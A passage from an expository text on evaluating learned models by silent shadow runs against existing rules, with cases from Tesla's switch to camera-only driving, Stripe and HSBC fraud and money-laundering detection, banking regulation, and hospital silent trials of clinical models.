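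Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described the change at a computer-vision conference that June. His team wrote rules, called *triggers*, to find situations in which the cameras might fail. The triggers ran on customers' cars and selected video for possible use in training. Some fired when two cameras gave conflicting detections of an object, or when camera and radar readings conflicted. Others looked for situations engineers expected to be difficult, such as entering or leaving a tunnel or following a car with objects on its roof. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) reports that the team developed more than 200 triggers over four months, and Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR '21* (2021) gives the number as 221. When someone asked whether a computer could invent the triggers, Karpathy replied that a person has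 to realise that a tunnel is a challenge.

The team trained a first network and installed it in customers' cars, where it ran without controlling anything. The cars compared its output with the old network's output, the radar data and the driver's behaviour. Engineers adjusted the triggers, turned wrong predictions into permanent tests, added similar examples to the training data and trained the network again. They went through this cycle seven times.

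The final dataset contained a million ten-second videos with 6 billion labelled objects and took up 1.5 petabytes. The videos total about 2,800 hours, less than a fifth of the time that Winner and colleagues estimate a German driver spends at the wheel in a lifetime. But Tesla selected them from a much larger amount of driving, so they should contain many more unusual situations than 2,800 hours of ordinary driving would.

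Tesla labelled most of this data automatically, with networks too large to run in a car. These networks could process each video forwards and backwards, so they could use a later frame to identify a car that was hard to see in an earlier one. Engineers checked the results against radar data, and people made corrections. This is a good use of hindsight, but because the network learned partly from the radar data, later agreement between the two was not fully independent evidence that the network was accurate.

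#### The evidence for the change

According to Dynamically Typed, the new system had higher precision and recall than the old one. Karpathy said that vision had become a hundred times better than the radar, which was starting to contribute noise. Yoney (2021) explains in *Watch Tesla Vision Development Explained By Company's AI Guru* that radar's poor vertical resolution can make a manhole cover or an overpass look like an obstacle, which may cause sudden braking.

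Yoney also quotes Musk's argument for relying on cameras: "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" Musk's answer was vision, because it is much more precise. That is sensible if the system must always follow the same sensor, but it does not establish which sensor was right in a particular case. Even if vision were right in 99 of every 100 disagreements, the other one could be a stopped lorry that only the radar had detected. Tesla's triggers brought such cases to engineers' attention, which was a better use of the disagreements than always preferring one sensor.

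Outside experts doubted that more data would be enough. In IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, Leaf Jiang, who runs a company that makes a competing camera system, points out that software that infers distance from an image can confuse an adult 50 metres away with a child 25 metres away. Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University argues that some situations are unique, so no training set can include them. Marc Pollefeys of ETH Zurich says that three different sensors are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake at once. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to assume that errors are independent, but the case for independence is stronger for sensors that work on different physical principles than for programs written from the same specification.

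### Complaints of unexpected braking

Within months, drivers reported that their cars braked for no visible reason, which they called phantom braking. In February 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The opening notice, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2022), lists 354 complaints received over nine months and no crashes. By the time NHTSA (2022) asked Tesla for information that May, the number of complaints had more than doubled.

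| Date | Complaints to NHTSA so far |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 99 |
| 16 February 2022 | 354 (314 in the closing report) |
| 4 May 2022 | 758 |
| 29 June 2026 | 1,182 |

NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything. The closing report, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers 695,000 cars and counts 25,731 complaints that Tesla received. Typically, a car using cruise control on a fast road slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour in one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Investigators found no collisions and judged the demonstrated hazard low, but NHTSA noted that closing the case is not a finding that no safety defect exists.

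The complaints concerned the cruise control and the driver-assistance features built on it, not the separate emergency braking system. They therefore do not show whether the cars became better or worse at braking in a real emergency, which matters if the case is used as an example of replacing a safety function. A false alarm from the cruise control can still cause a crash if the driver behind is too close.

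### Whether the shadow run failed

Some of the evidence points to the removal of radar as a cause. NHTSA found that Tesla's complaint and field data partly matched the mid-2021 timing of the change. Shadows on a sunny road are also more likely to confuse a camera than a radar.

If the new network was the cause, the complaints count against the shadow method, because it should detect false braking well. When the candidate calls for braking and the driver continues safely at the same speed, the log contains good evidence of a false alarm, with no need to simulate a different drive. The events were also common enough for a large fleet to record them. As a very rough guide, if the complaints to Tesla had all come from one year in which each of the 695,000 cars drove 14,000 kilometres, the rate would have been one complaint per 380,000 kilometres. Ten million kilometres of shadow driving would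 then contain about 26 incidents serious enough for someone to complain. The true rate could be lower, because the complaints came in over several years, or higher, because many drivers never complain.

The shadow run may nevertheless have worked as intended. It tested a network that detects and measures objects, but a car also needs software that decides how hard to brake for them. Depending on that software, the same false detection could cause a slight slowdown or an alarming one. Tesla released updates to software affecting unexpected deceleration in February and March 2022, and complaints later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The decline may mean that the updates fixed a fault in the braking decisions, but it could also reflect an improved detection network or owners losing interest in complaining.

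Publicity probably accounts for some of the rise in complaints. NHTSA notes that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of its own investigation and several media reports. Electrek (2022) had covered the problem before the investigation began, and a similar Washington Post story reached many more people early that February. In the eleven weeks after the investigation opened, NHTSA received more complaints than in the previous nine months. This is more likely because drivers learned where to complain than because the cars suddenly got worse, particularly as Tesla was releasing fixes during those weeks.

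Alternatively, Tesla's engineers may have seen the false alarms in the log and judged them acceptable, given the radar's own false alarms and the other improvements. The fault would then lie in the release decision. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the rates of false braking per kilometre in the last shadow round, after release, and in similar cars with radar. Complaint counts don't provide these rates, but they do show that a widely reported fault reached customers despite a large shadow programme. Removing radar plausibly contributed to the fault.

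Later investigations have concerned missed hazards, which are more serious than false braking. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes one that NHTSA opened in October 2024 into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, which the driver must supervise constantly. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars and followed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators wanted to know whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond properly. The crashes happened in conditions where cameras are known to struggle, but four crashes cannot establish that a car with radar would have done better.

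Removing the radar also makes this kind of fault harder to find in future shadow runs. On a foggy road, a car with both sensors can record that the radar detected an obstacle and the cameras did not, even if the driver never noticed it. If the car has only cameras, the only evidence of the missed obstacle comes from the driver, who may be unable to see through the same fog, or from what happens next. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, still equips its cars with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The extra sensors are expensive, but they let engineers check one kind of measurement against another on every journey.

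## Shadow runs in fraud and money-laundering detection

Card payments are in some ways easier to test on than car journeys. Each payment is a separate decision, so engineers can compare a rule with a candidate model without simulating how a journey would have gone differently, and cardholders usually report fraud once they notice it. But when a rule blocks a payment, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent.

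Financial companies use rules in two ways. The first is *payment blocking*, which happens before the money moves. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, describes how this works at Stripe, which processes online payments for other businesses. A business can write its own rules, such as blocking every payment above $100. A learned model also scores each payment using thousands of signals, including whether the buyer's internet address is in the country where the card was issued and how many times the card was declined in the past day.

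The second is *transaction monitoring*, which happens after the money has moved. A rule triggers an alert when activity matches a pattern associated with money laundering, such as funds that enter an account and quickly leave it. An investigator then examines the customer's activity, and if it still looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the authorities.

In both fields, engineers call the system making live decisions the *champion* and its proposed replacement the *challenger*. The challenger may run silently on every case, as in other shadow runs, or decide a share of live cases in an A/B test. A silent run doesn't compare the two on equal terms, because the champion's decisions determine which outcomes anyone will see.

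### What a blocked payment hides

Suppose the million decisions in the running example are card payments, 1,200 of them fraudulent. That is close to the real rate, which Stripe's *How we built it* puts at about 1 in 1,000. The company learns of a fraud through a *chargeback*, in which the cardholder disputes the payment and the seller has to return the money.

| Invented example | Payments | What happens | Real frauds | Frauds the company learns of |
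|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both fire** | 900 | Blocked | 760 | None |
| **Only rule fires** | 100 | Blocked | 40 | None |
| **Only candidate fires** | 300 | Allowed | 200 | 200 |
| **Neither fires** | 998,700 | Allowed | 200 | 200 |

Selective labels make the candidate look worse than it is. The candidate would raise 100 false alarms that the rule did not, and the company can count all of them because those payments went through and nobody disputed them. It would also avoid 60 of the rule's false alarms, but the rule blocked those payments, so the company has no record that they were legitimate. The candidate therefore appears to add 100 false alarms, when the true increase is 40.

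Treating every blocked payment as a fraud biases the comparison against the candidate. The candidate appears to miss 100 frauds that the rule catches when it really misses 40, so its apparent advantage falls from 160 extra frauds caught to 100. Complaints from blocked customers correct some of these errors, but some customers shop elsewhere without complaining.

Chargebacks reveal the 200 frauds that both components missed, whereas a hospital or carmaker would have to search for its misses. In transaction monitoring, by contrast, investigators examine the customers the rule flagged and mostly ignore the rest, so the bank knows a lot about the rule's false alarms and little about its misses.

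Hidden false alarms also accumulate. In *Beware of False Positive Accumulation*, Blevins describes building one fraud model after another on top of analysts' rules. Chargebacks fell with each new model, but the company could not see how many good payments it was now refusing.

### Late disputes and fraudsters who adapt

A cardholder may take from a week to two months to notice a fraud and dispute it. Manapat therefore leaves a gap of 60 days between the last test payments and a model's launch, so a model that goes live at the end of December is last tested on payments from October. The results of a shadow run need the same delay before they are counted. Suppose the candidate flags 300 payments that the existing rules do not, and 200 of them are fraudulent. If the company counts the results when only half of the disputes have arrived, the candidate will seem to have raised 200 false alarms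 instead of 100.

Fraudsters also react when a payment is refused. Manapat notes that a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. During a shadow run, a fraudster whose payment the rule allows gets the goods and has no reason to try again, even if the candidate flagged the payment. If the candidate had blocked it, the fraudster might have tried a smaller amount or another card. Stolen card numbers typically cost $5 to $20, and some sellers refund buyers whose cards don't work, so a refusal costs the fraudster little. Some of the 200 extra frauds that the candidate caught in the log would therefore come back in another form. How many cannot be determined from the log, and a canary release can measure this only if it lasts long enough for fraudsters to react.

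But it is easy to blame fraudsters' adaptation for problems with other causes. In one of Manapat's examples, a company trains a fraud model at the end of 2013 and begins blocking payments with it. A year later, it trains a new model with the same method and the same amount of data, and the new one is much worse. Manapat attributes most of the drop to the first model, which had been blocking the frauds it detected, so the second model learned mainly from the ones it had missed.

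The same thing can happen to a candidate trained on payments that a rule allowed. If the rule blocks nearly all large payments from new countries, the training data will contain few frauds of that kind, and the candidate may treat such payments as harmless. In the shadow log, the candidate would then appear to be avoiding the rule's false alarms. The company would discover the mistake only after switching the rule off.

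### Letting some payments through at random

The remedy is to let through a small random share of the payments that the model would have blocked and see which turn out to be fraudulent. Manapat gives an invented example of a million payments, of which 100,000 score above the blocking limit of 50. The company lets 5 per cent of these through, or 5,000, and 4,000 of them are fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 that scored above the limit, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent. Another 10,000 frauds scored below the limit. The model therefore catches about 80,000 of the 90,000 frauds, or 89 per cent, and 80 per cent of the payments it flags are fraudulent.

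The company can let some payments through more often than others, as long as it weights each payment that goes through by one divided by its chance of going through. Reviewers weight entries from an unevenly sampled log the same way.

Stripe limits losses by letting through fewer of the obvious frauds. It lets through many payments that score just above the blocking threshold, where the model is least certain, but perhaps only one in 1,000 or 10,000 of those that score 100.

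When a learned model is replacing a rule, the most informative payments are the ones that only the rule would block. In the running example, a company might let half of those through, and 5 per cent of the payments that both components flagged. On average, it would see this:

| Blocked by the rule | Payments | Let through | Found fraudulent | Each counts as | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
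| **Both fire** | 900 | 45 | 38 | 20 | 760 |
| **Only rule fires** | 100 | 50 | 20 | 2 | 40 |

The estimated 40 and 760 frauds, plus the 400 already known from chargebacks, make a total of 1,200. The first estimate is accurate to within about 5 either way, and the second to within about 50. From these figures, the company can estimate that the candidate catches 80 per cent of all frauds and the rule 67 per cent, and that the candidate would avoid 60 of the rule's false alarms.

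The test lets through 58 frauds that the rule would have stopped. At an average of $600 each, they cost $34,800, partly offset by 37 good sales that would otherwise have been lost. A company that only wants to know which component is better can keep blocking payments that both the rule and the model flag, because these cancel out of the comparison. It would then allow 20 frauds, costing $12,000. Manapat suggests treating this loss as a budget, for example $10,000 a month that the risk team agrees to lose. The seller normally bears the loss from a chargeback, so a payment processor also has to decide who will cover the losses from the test.

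With this data, the company can test other candidates and other limits. Manapat illustrates this with four payments that went through. Two scored below 50, one of them fraudulent, and each has a weight of one. A legitimate payment just above 50 has a weight of four, and a fraudulent one at 65 has a weight of five. With the limit at 50, the payments that would be blocked have a total weight of nine, of which five is fraud, so precision is 56 per cent and recall is 83 per cent. Raising the limit to 62 would release the legitimate payment and still catch the fraud at 65, so precision would rise to 100 per cent and recall would stay the same. Four payments are too few to act on, but the same arithmetic works on millions, and the company doesn't have to try each new limit on its customers.

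Very small probabilities make the estimates unstable. A payment with one chance in 10,000 of going through counts as 10,000 payments when it does. Stripe first calculated its estimates over a moving 90-day window, and they jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window. Repeated attempts cause another problem, because ten tries with one stolen card are not independent. Manapat's solution is to make one random choice per checkout session, which allows or blocks every attempt in it.

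The method suits payments because the loss from each error is a limited sum of money. A carmaker could not have its cars ignore a random 5 per cent of emergency-braking alarms to find out which were false.

### HSBC replaces its monitoring rules

HSBC moved from rules to a learned model for money-laundering detection, Dynamic Risk Assessment, which it developed with Google and piloted in 2021. Samtani (2025) interviewed Olivier Franses, the bank's head of financial crime detection in Asia Pacific, in *Shedding Light on HSBC’s Use of Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*. HSBC put the model into use in Singapore in late 2022, in Hong Kong in 2023, and in India, Malaysia and Australia in 2024. By April 2025 it covered more than 85 per cent of the bank's customers in Asia.

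HSBC reports in *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* that it finds two to four times as much financial crime as before, with 60 per cent fewer false positives, while checking about 980 million transactions a month. A Google Cloud page written in HSBC's voice says the bank finds twice as much in commercial banking and almost four times as much in retail banking. It also describes the 60 per cent reduction as applying to all alerts rather than only false positives.

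Those two versions of the 60 per cent figure can both be roughly right only if very few of the old alerts were real. If 2 in every 100 were real, the new system would replace those 100 alerts with 4 to 8 real cases and about 39 false alarms. Total alerts would fall by 53 to 57 per cent, and the share that were real would rise from 2 per cent to between 9 and 17 per cent. If 20 in every 100 were real, total alerts would fall by 28 per cent at most.

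An improvement this large is probably real, but HSBC's page gives no method, and factors other than the model may have contributed. "Financial crime" here probably means cases that the bank's own investigators found suspicious, since few reports lead to a conviction that the bank hears about. HSBC also changed how it investigates. It used to pass alerts through two levels of staff before the riskier ones reached a specialist, and now sends every alert directly to a skilled investigator, who may recognise more cases. *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system* (O'Donogue) quotes Nish Ranatunga, the bank's head of financial crime risk models, as saying that there were more than twice as many suspicious activity reports as under the old rules, and that machine learning was not the only reason.

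Other controls can change the number of alerts too. *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), published by Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, describes a digital bank that cut its monitoring alerts by 25 per cent, largely by checking customers' photographs when they opened accounts. A bank that made such a change between the two periods it was comparing could easily credit the new monitoring model with the drop in alerts. Running the old and new systems on the same customers at the same time avoids this mistake.

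### The dispute over parallel runs

Banks call it a *parallel run* when the old and new monitoring systems operate at the same time. The Wolfsberg Group (2025) published its case against parallel runs on 27 August 2025. It prefers tests on historical data.

The Wolfsberg Group argues that a new model doesn't have to catch everything the old rules did, partly because banks now detect crime in more ways. Their first monitoring rules were almost their only means of detection, but they now also have specialist investigators, analysts who search for particular crimes, and better-trained branch staff. The group adds that some of the old reports were defensive, filed to protect the bank rather than because anyone had good evidence of a crime, so requiring a new model to reproduce them would preserve a fault.

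The group's own procedure still compares the two systems. It includes a review of the old reports that the new system missed, and has experts rate a sample of the alerts that only the new system raised. These are the two kinds of disagreement in a shadow log. So the group objects mainly to keeping the old system running for a fixed period to make the comparison.

#### The case for keeping them

HSBC's experience gives one reason to run both systems on live data. Franses says that when transactions go missing from the data feed, a rule-based system soon produces fewer alerts, and staff notice. The learned model draws on a longer history, so a customer's score can stay high even when recent transactions are missing, and nothing looks wrong. HSBC had to add more data checks. A rule running alongside the model would have shown the same drop in alerts, but a test on historical data cannot reveal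 a fault that appears only in the live feed.

Historical data also depend on what the old system flagged. A bank can measure recall only against crimes it knows about, and it found many of those through its existing rules. Somebody has to investigate the new model's additional alerts to judge them, which is easier while the account is open and staff can still question the customer than two years later.

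Running the rules in parallel also helps show which patterns the model covers. A rule for rapid movement of funds covers that pattern by design, but Franses says it is harder to show a regulator what a learned model covers, especially patterns the bank has never encountered. HSBC argued that performance on known risks was so high that it would also be high on unfamiliar ones. This is a weak inference, because a model can be excellent on common cases and poor on rare ones. A parallel run would list every case in which a particular rule fired and the model did not. It would not help with patterns that never occur during the run, and invented test cases would be better for those.

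The most serious objection to a shadow run is that it delays detection. If a new model finds twice as much crime, six months of silent testing leaves half of the crime it could have found uninvestigated. But monitoring alerts do not stop payments, so a bank can investigate alerts from both systems at once. It gains the new detections immediately and keeps the old ones while it assesses how useful they are. This creates extra work for investigators. Based on HSBC's figures, and again assuming that few of the old alerts were real, the new model would increase the number of alerts by about half, or by less if the two systems often flag the same customers.

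This kind of parallel run is worth keeping, provided the bank sets an end date and doesn't require the two systems to agree.

Practice varies among banks in Hong Kong. HKMA describes a global bank that had to show several regulators that it would detect at least as much risk as before. HKMA does not name the bank, but its system has the same name and results as HSBC's. A regional bank in the same publication still runs its existing monitoring system alongside two learned models. One model ranks the alerts, and the other scores each customer from 0 to 1 using a wider range of behaviour. HKMA expects banks to combine rules with models rather than eliminate the rules, and the Wolfsberg Group also recommends a mixture.

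### What regulators ask for

Comparing a candidate model with existing rules can create a problem for the bank. If the model finds 200 suspicious customers whom the rules missed, the bank has written evidence that its controls were inadequate. In 2018, five American agencies tried to reassure banks about this. According to U.S. Treasury's *Treasury’s FinCEN and Federal Banking Agencies Issue Joint Statement*, a pilot programme should not in itself lead to criticism from supervisors, even if it fails. A pilot that exposes gaps in a bank's existing controls "will not necessarily" lead to supervisory action. That wording leaves the agencies free to act, so a cautious bank might still avoid running the comparison.

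#### American guidance on models

The main American guidance on models is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued it in April 2026 to replace SR 11-7, which dated from 2011. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on money-laundering models that the Wolfsberg Group had cited in support of faster change. SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. The definition excludes deterministic rules that have no such theory behind their design or use.

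Under this definition, a rule that blocks payments above $500 from a new country would probably not count as a model, but a learned replacement would. The replacement would then face validation and monitoring that the rule never did. The extra scrutiny is reasonable because the model is harder to understand, but it also makes keeping a bad rule less work than replacing it. A rule whose threshold came from a statistical analysis is harder to classify, since it arguably has a theory behind it.

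The guidance also separates two kinds of evidence that people easily confuse in a shadow run. *Benchmarking* compares a model with another model, and the agencies mention it as one way to assess whether a model's design is sound. *Outcomes analysis* compares a model's output with what happened. High agreement with the old rule is at most a benchmark. Outcomes analysis of blocked payments needs something like Stripe's random sample, because otherwise there are no outcomes to compare with the model's output.

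The 2011 guidance, published by the OCC (2011), the agency that supervises national banks, was more explicit. It warned that a good match with a benchmark could give a bank "a false degree of comfort". It also recommended *parallel outcomes analysis*, which tests the original and adjusted models against real outcomes. If the adjusted model did not do better, the bank would probably have to change it further before using it. The new guidance's section on outcomes analysis omits this test, although banks can still use it.

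The new guidance also gives banks more freedom in other ways. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, and they expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete if it controls the risk, for example by limiting the model's use. The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, but the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces a plan to ask for information on how banks use them.

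#### The bunq case

A Dutch case tested how far a regulator can dictate a bank's method. The online bank bunq assigned each new retail customer a "regular user profile" derived from data analysis and AI. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* gives the example of a customer aged 18 to 60 with up to 150 payments a month and a balance of at most €10,000. The bank then monitored customers and questioned those who no longer fitted their profile.

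The Dutch central bank, DNB, objected that this relied on an assumption about customers instead of investigating why they wanted an account. In 2019 it ordered bunq to change its procedures, and bunq went to court. On 18 October 2022, the country's highest administrative court for economic matters ruled largely in bunq's favour. According to Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed*, the judges reasoned that the law requires a bank to know the purpose of the relationship but does not prescribe how it finds out. They accepted that a reasoned assumption, checked against later behaviour, could be enough. They also rejected DNB's claim that bunq could not monitor transactions properly when its retail customers shared one profile.

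*Bunq can use AI to check for money laundering, court rules* (DutchNews.nl, 2022) covers a ruling that the Dutch central bank (DNB) had not proved bunq's method unlawful. The court did not find that the method caught more money laundering than conventional checks. The bank lost on two points, its investigation of where customers' money came from and its handling of politically prominent customers.

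In May 2025 DNB fined bunq €2.6 million for failures that predated the ruling, between January 2021 and May 2022. DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025) bases the fine on four high-risk customers' files, in which staff had not properly followed up signs of possible crime. The full decision in Dutch, *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025), records that bunq acknowledged in 2023 that it might have accidentally missed some risk indicators in the files DNB examined. DNB rejected bunq's objection, and the bank appealed in November 2025.

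These were mainly failures to act on alerts, so a better detection model would not have prevented them. But DNB also found that bunq could not explain why it had reported some transactions and not others with similar characteristics. Banks use such decisions to train and evaluate monitoring models. If investigators report one payment but not a similar one, the bank cannot use their decisions to tell whether a rule or a candidate model was right to flag either.

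## Silent trials in hospitals

A silent trial is the hospital version of a shadow run. The people treating the patients do not see the model's answers. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) places this stage between developing a model and testing it in patients' care. Hospitals have one advantage over banks, because doctors keep examining patients whatever the model's answer and often reach a diagnosis. But doctors also treat those patients, and successful treatment can prevent the harm that an alarm predicted.

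Hospitals have no formal guidelines for running these trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, published in Nature Health in 2026, covers studies from 2015 to 2025. The reviewers found 891 articles, of which 75 met their criteria. The great majority reported technical measures such as precision and recall. Far fewer checked the model's answers against the findings of clinicians on site, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. Such checks matter because a model can score well against diagnosis codes in a database even if clerks entered the codes for billing and the ward's doctors would dispute many of them.

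Studies also use different names for the same stage, including "shadow trial" and "silent evaluation", which makes the evidence hard to collect. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched more broadly for studies of clinical AI after development but included only 18, few of which followed a model in live use.

The Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI) is trying to write the missing guidance. Melissa McCradden, a co-author of both the scoping review and Kwong's study, leads the group. University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025) describes plans for interviews about current practice, a survey of experts, and materials for patients, clinicians and developers. The group prefers the term "translational trial" because it wants hospitals to examine workload, cost, law and public acceptance as well as accuracy.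 In University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI*, McCradden calls the silent trial an "algorithm graveyard", based on experience at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), she would like such trials to become mandatory. A mandate would achieve little without agreement on what to measure, since a hospital could comply by reporting one accuracy figure.

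### The kidney model that flagged everyone

The Toronto hospital's own kidney study is the clearest example of what a silent trial can catch. It concerned infants with hydronephrosis, in which urine drains poorly and one or both kidneys swell. Most never needed surgery, but some had an obstruction that surgeons had to clear. Doctors usually repeat ultrasound scans every three to six months for several years, and some children also have tests that involve radiation or a catheter. Kwong and colleagues hoped a model could predict from one ultrasound which kidneys would need surgery, and spare other children some of the tests.

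They measured the model's *discrimination*, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.90 on a random fifth of the development data. The team also set a cut-off intended to catch 90 per cent of obstructed kidneys, because a missed obstruction would do the most harm.

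From August to December 2020, a separate research team recorded the model's predictions for new patients while the clinicians worked as usual. Discrimination fell to 0.50. The model flagged all 523 kidney scans, 136 with an obstruction and 387 without. It therefore caught every obstruction, but measuring only the share caught would have missed the false alarms.

The team first suspected differences between the patients. The new children were younger, averaging 35 weeks old compared with 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adding age and kidney side to the model barely helped. The image files were the cause, because the model had learned from processed JPEG files and the new scans were PNG files, some processed and some not. Cropping and adjusting the new images to match the old ones did not solve the problem, but saving them as JPEGs and reloading them did.

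| Test | Discrimination | Obstructed kidneys caught | Unobstructed kidneys cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Images also saved as JPEGs | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

JPEG compression discards fine detail and leaves faint patterns, so the model may have come to depend on features unrelated to kidneys. Kwong and colleagues did not establish which features. A replay on the original stored images could not have exposed the fault, because those images were all in the format that worked.

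The second silent trial was necessary because the team had used the first to repair the model. It covered 711 scans from 202 children. Since many children contributed several scans, the study's confidence intervals are probably too narrow. At the chosen cut-off, about four in five of the model's flags were still false alarms.

This model was meant to support doctors' judgement, not replace a rule, so nobody ran a rule beside it. But the study's table of patient characteristics includes the width of each kidney's urine-collecting space, which allows a rough comparison. In the second trial, a rule that flagged every width above 9 millimetres would have caught 92 per cent of obstructed kidneys and cleared 68 per cent of the others. Sorting the kidneys into the table's four width bands gives a discrimination of about 0.90, almost the same as the model's.

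The comparison probably makes the rule look more accurate than it is, because the study counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery, and surgeons are likely to consider the width when deciding whether to operate. Even so, a silent trial without a simple baseline can show that a model works, but not that it is needed.

Most failures are less dramatic. Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) ran 12 models silently at Stanford for five weeks in *DEPLOYR*. Each predicted whether a blood test that a doctor had just ordered would come back abnormal. All 12 had lower discrimination than on historical data, with drops ranging from 0.01 for calcium to 0.08 for sodium. Possible reasons include changes in the patients, information in the historical database that was not yet available when the doctor placed the order, and errors in matching fields between databases. A doctor using the sodium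 model would be unlikely to notice its drop from 0.79 to 0.71. Measuring it cost less than $300 in cloud computing, although the staff who built the system cost far more.

### Medication alerts

Prescribing software usually relies on rules, such as a maximum dose or a list of drugs that patients should not take together. Doctors dismiss most of the resulting warnings. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which doctors overrode between 62 and 95 per cent of them.

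*Better medicine through machine learning* describes MedAware, a commercial system that learns from past records which prescriptions are likely for which patients and raises an alert when a new one is very improbable. For example, it might flag a diabetes drug for a patient with no sign of diabetes, even if nobody had written a rule about that drug. An unusual prescription may still be correct, so somebody has to check whether the alerts are useful.

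*Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* (2020) reports an early comparison of a machine learning system, MedAware, with existing rules. Researchers replayed outpatient records from 2009 to 2013 from two American medical centres, and MedAware generated 10,668 alerts. The rules would not have produced 68.2 per cent of them. Reviewers read the medical records for a random sample of 300 alerts and judged 79.7 per cent of the sample clinically valid.

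That figure includes both alerts that the rules also raised and alerts that only the model raised. If the sample matched the full set of alerts, the shared alerts made up 31.8 per cent of it. Even if every shared alert was valid, the model-only alerts must have supplied the other 47.9 percentage points, so at least about 70 per cent of them were valid. This is good evidence that the model found problems the rules missed. But the study's abstract reports no review of the alerts that only the rules raised, so it gives no reason to switch the rules off.

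Other studies of MedAware found similar results. In an earlier chart review, three-quarters of its alerts were valid, and three-quarters of those (56 per cent of all alerts) were clinically useful. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* describes its use in live care, where it raised 282 alerts on 78,017 prescriptions and clinicians changed or stopped 135 of the flagged prescriptions. About half the alerts led to a change, which compares well with rules that doctors usually override, though the changed prescriptions were not necessarily dangerous.

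Jeong and colleagues kept the rules and added a learned model. Their system checks prescriptions for anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. It has 44 rules about individual patients, 1,129 about drug combinations, and a model trained on past prescriptions and whether pharmacists had corrected them. At three Korean hospitals, at least two pharmacists independently reviewed all 1,880 prescriptions in the validation periods, including those that raised no alert.

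The rules and the model rarely flagged the same prescription. The published counts imply that the rules flagged 381 prescriptions and the model 156, with 15 in common, so the model's positive agreement with the rules was about 4 per cent. The study does not report which component's alerts led to corrections, so it does not show which was right more often when they differed. Many of the model's alerts at one hospital probably came from missing laboratory results.

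Together, the rules and the model flagged all 120 prescriptions that the pharmacists thought needed correction. By the rule of three, the combined system could still miss up to 2.5 per cent of such prescriptions. It flagged between 19 and 32 per cent of everything it checked. Each validation period lasted only one to five days. An earlier pilot on live data had revealed that the system was retrieving outdated laboratory results and miscalculating how long patients had been on treatment. The team revised nine rules and added six.

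### Electrocardiograms and blocked arteries

When a clot blocks an artery that supplies the heart, doctors need to reopen it quickly. They use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to help decide whom to send for emergency treatment. The written criteria require the ST segment, a short stretch of the trace after each beat's main spike, to be at least 1 millimetre above its normal level in two neighbouring leads. In two of the chest leads, the threshold is higher and depends on age and sex.

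The learned alternative is Queen of Hearts, a neural network from the Slovak company Powerful Medical. It scores an ECG from 0 to 1 and normally gives a positive result above 0.5. Its developers trained it on more than 18,000 recordings and used X-ray images of the arteries to determine the correct answers, so it did not simply learn to copy the written criteria.

In *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, Lindow, Nyström and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to stored ECGs from 24,511 patients who came to five Swedish emergency departments with chest pain. Without seeing either method's results, and mostly without seeing the ECG, doctors had determined which patients had a blocked artery. The study's counts can fill in the four cells that are normally incomplete in a shadow log.

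| Swedish emergency departments | Patients | Blocked artery | No blocked artery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both fire** | 149 | 100 | 49 |
| **Only AI fires** | 331 | 143 | 188 |
| **Only criteria fire** | 462 | 7 | 455 |
| **Neither fires** | 23,569 | 217 | 23,352 |
| **Total** | 24,511 | 467 | 24,044 |

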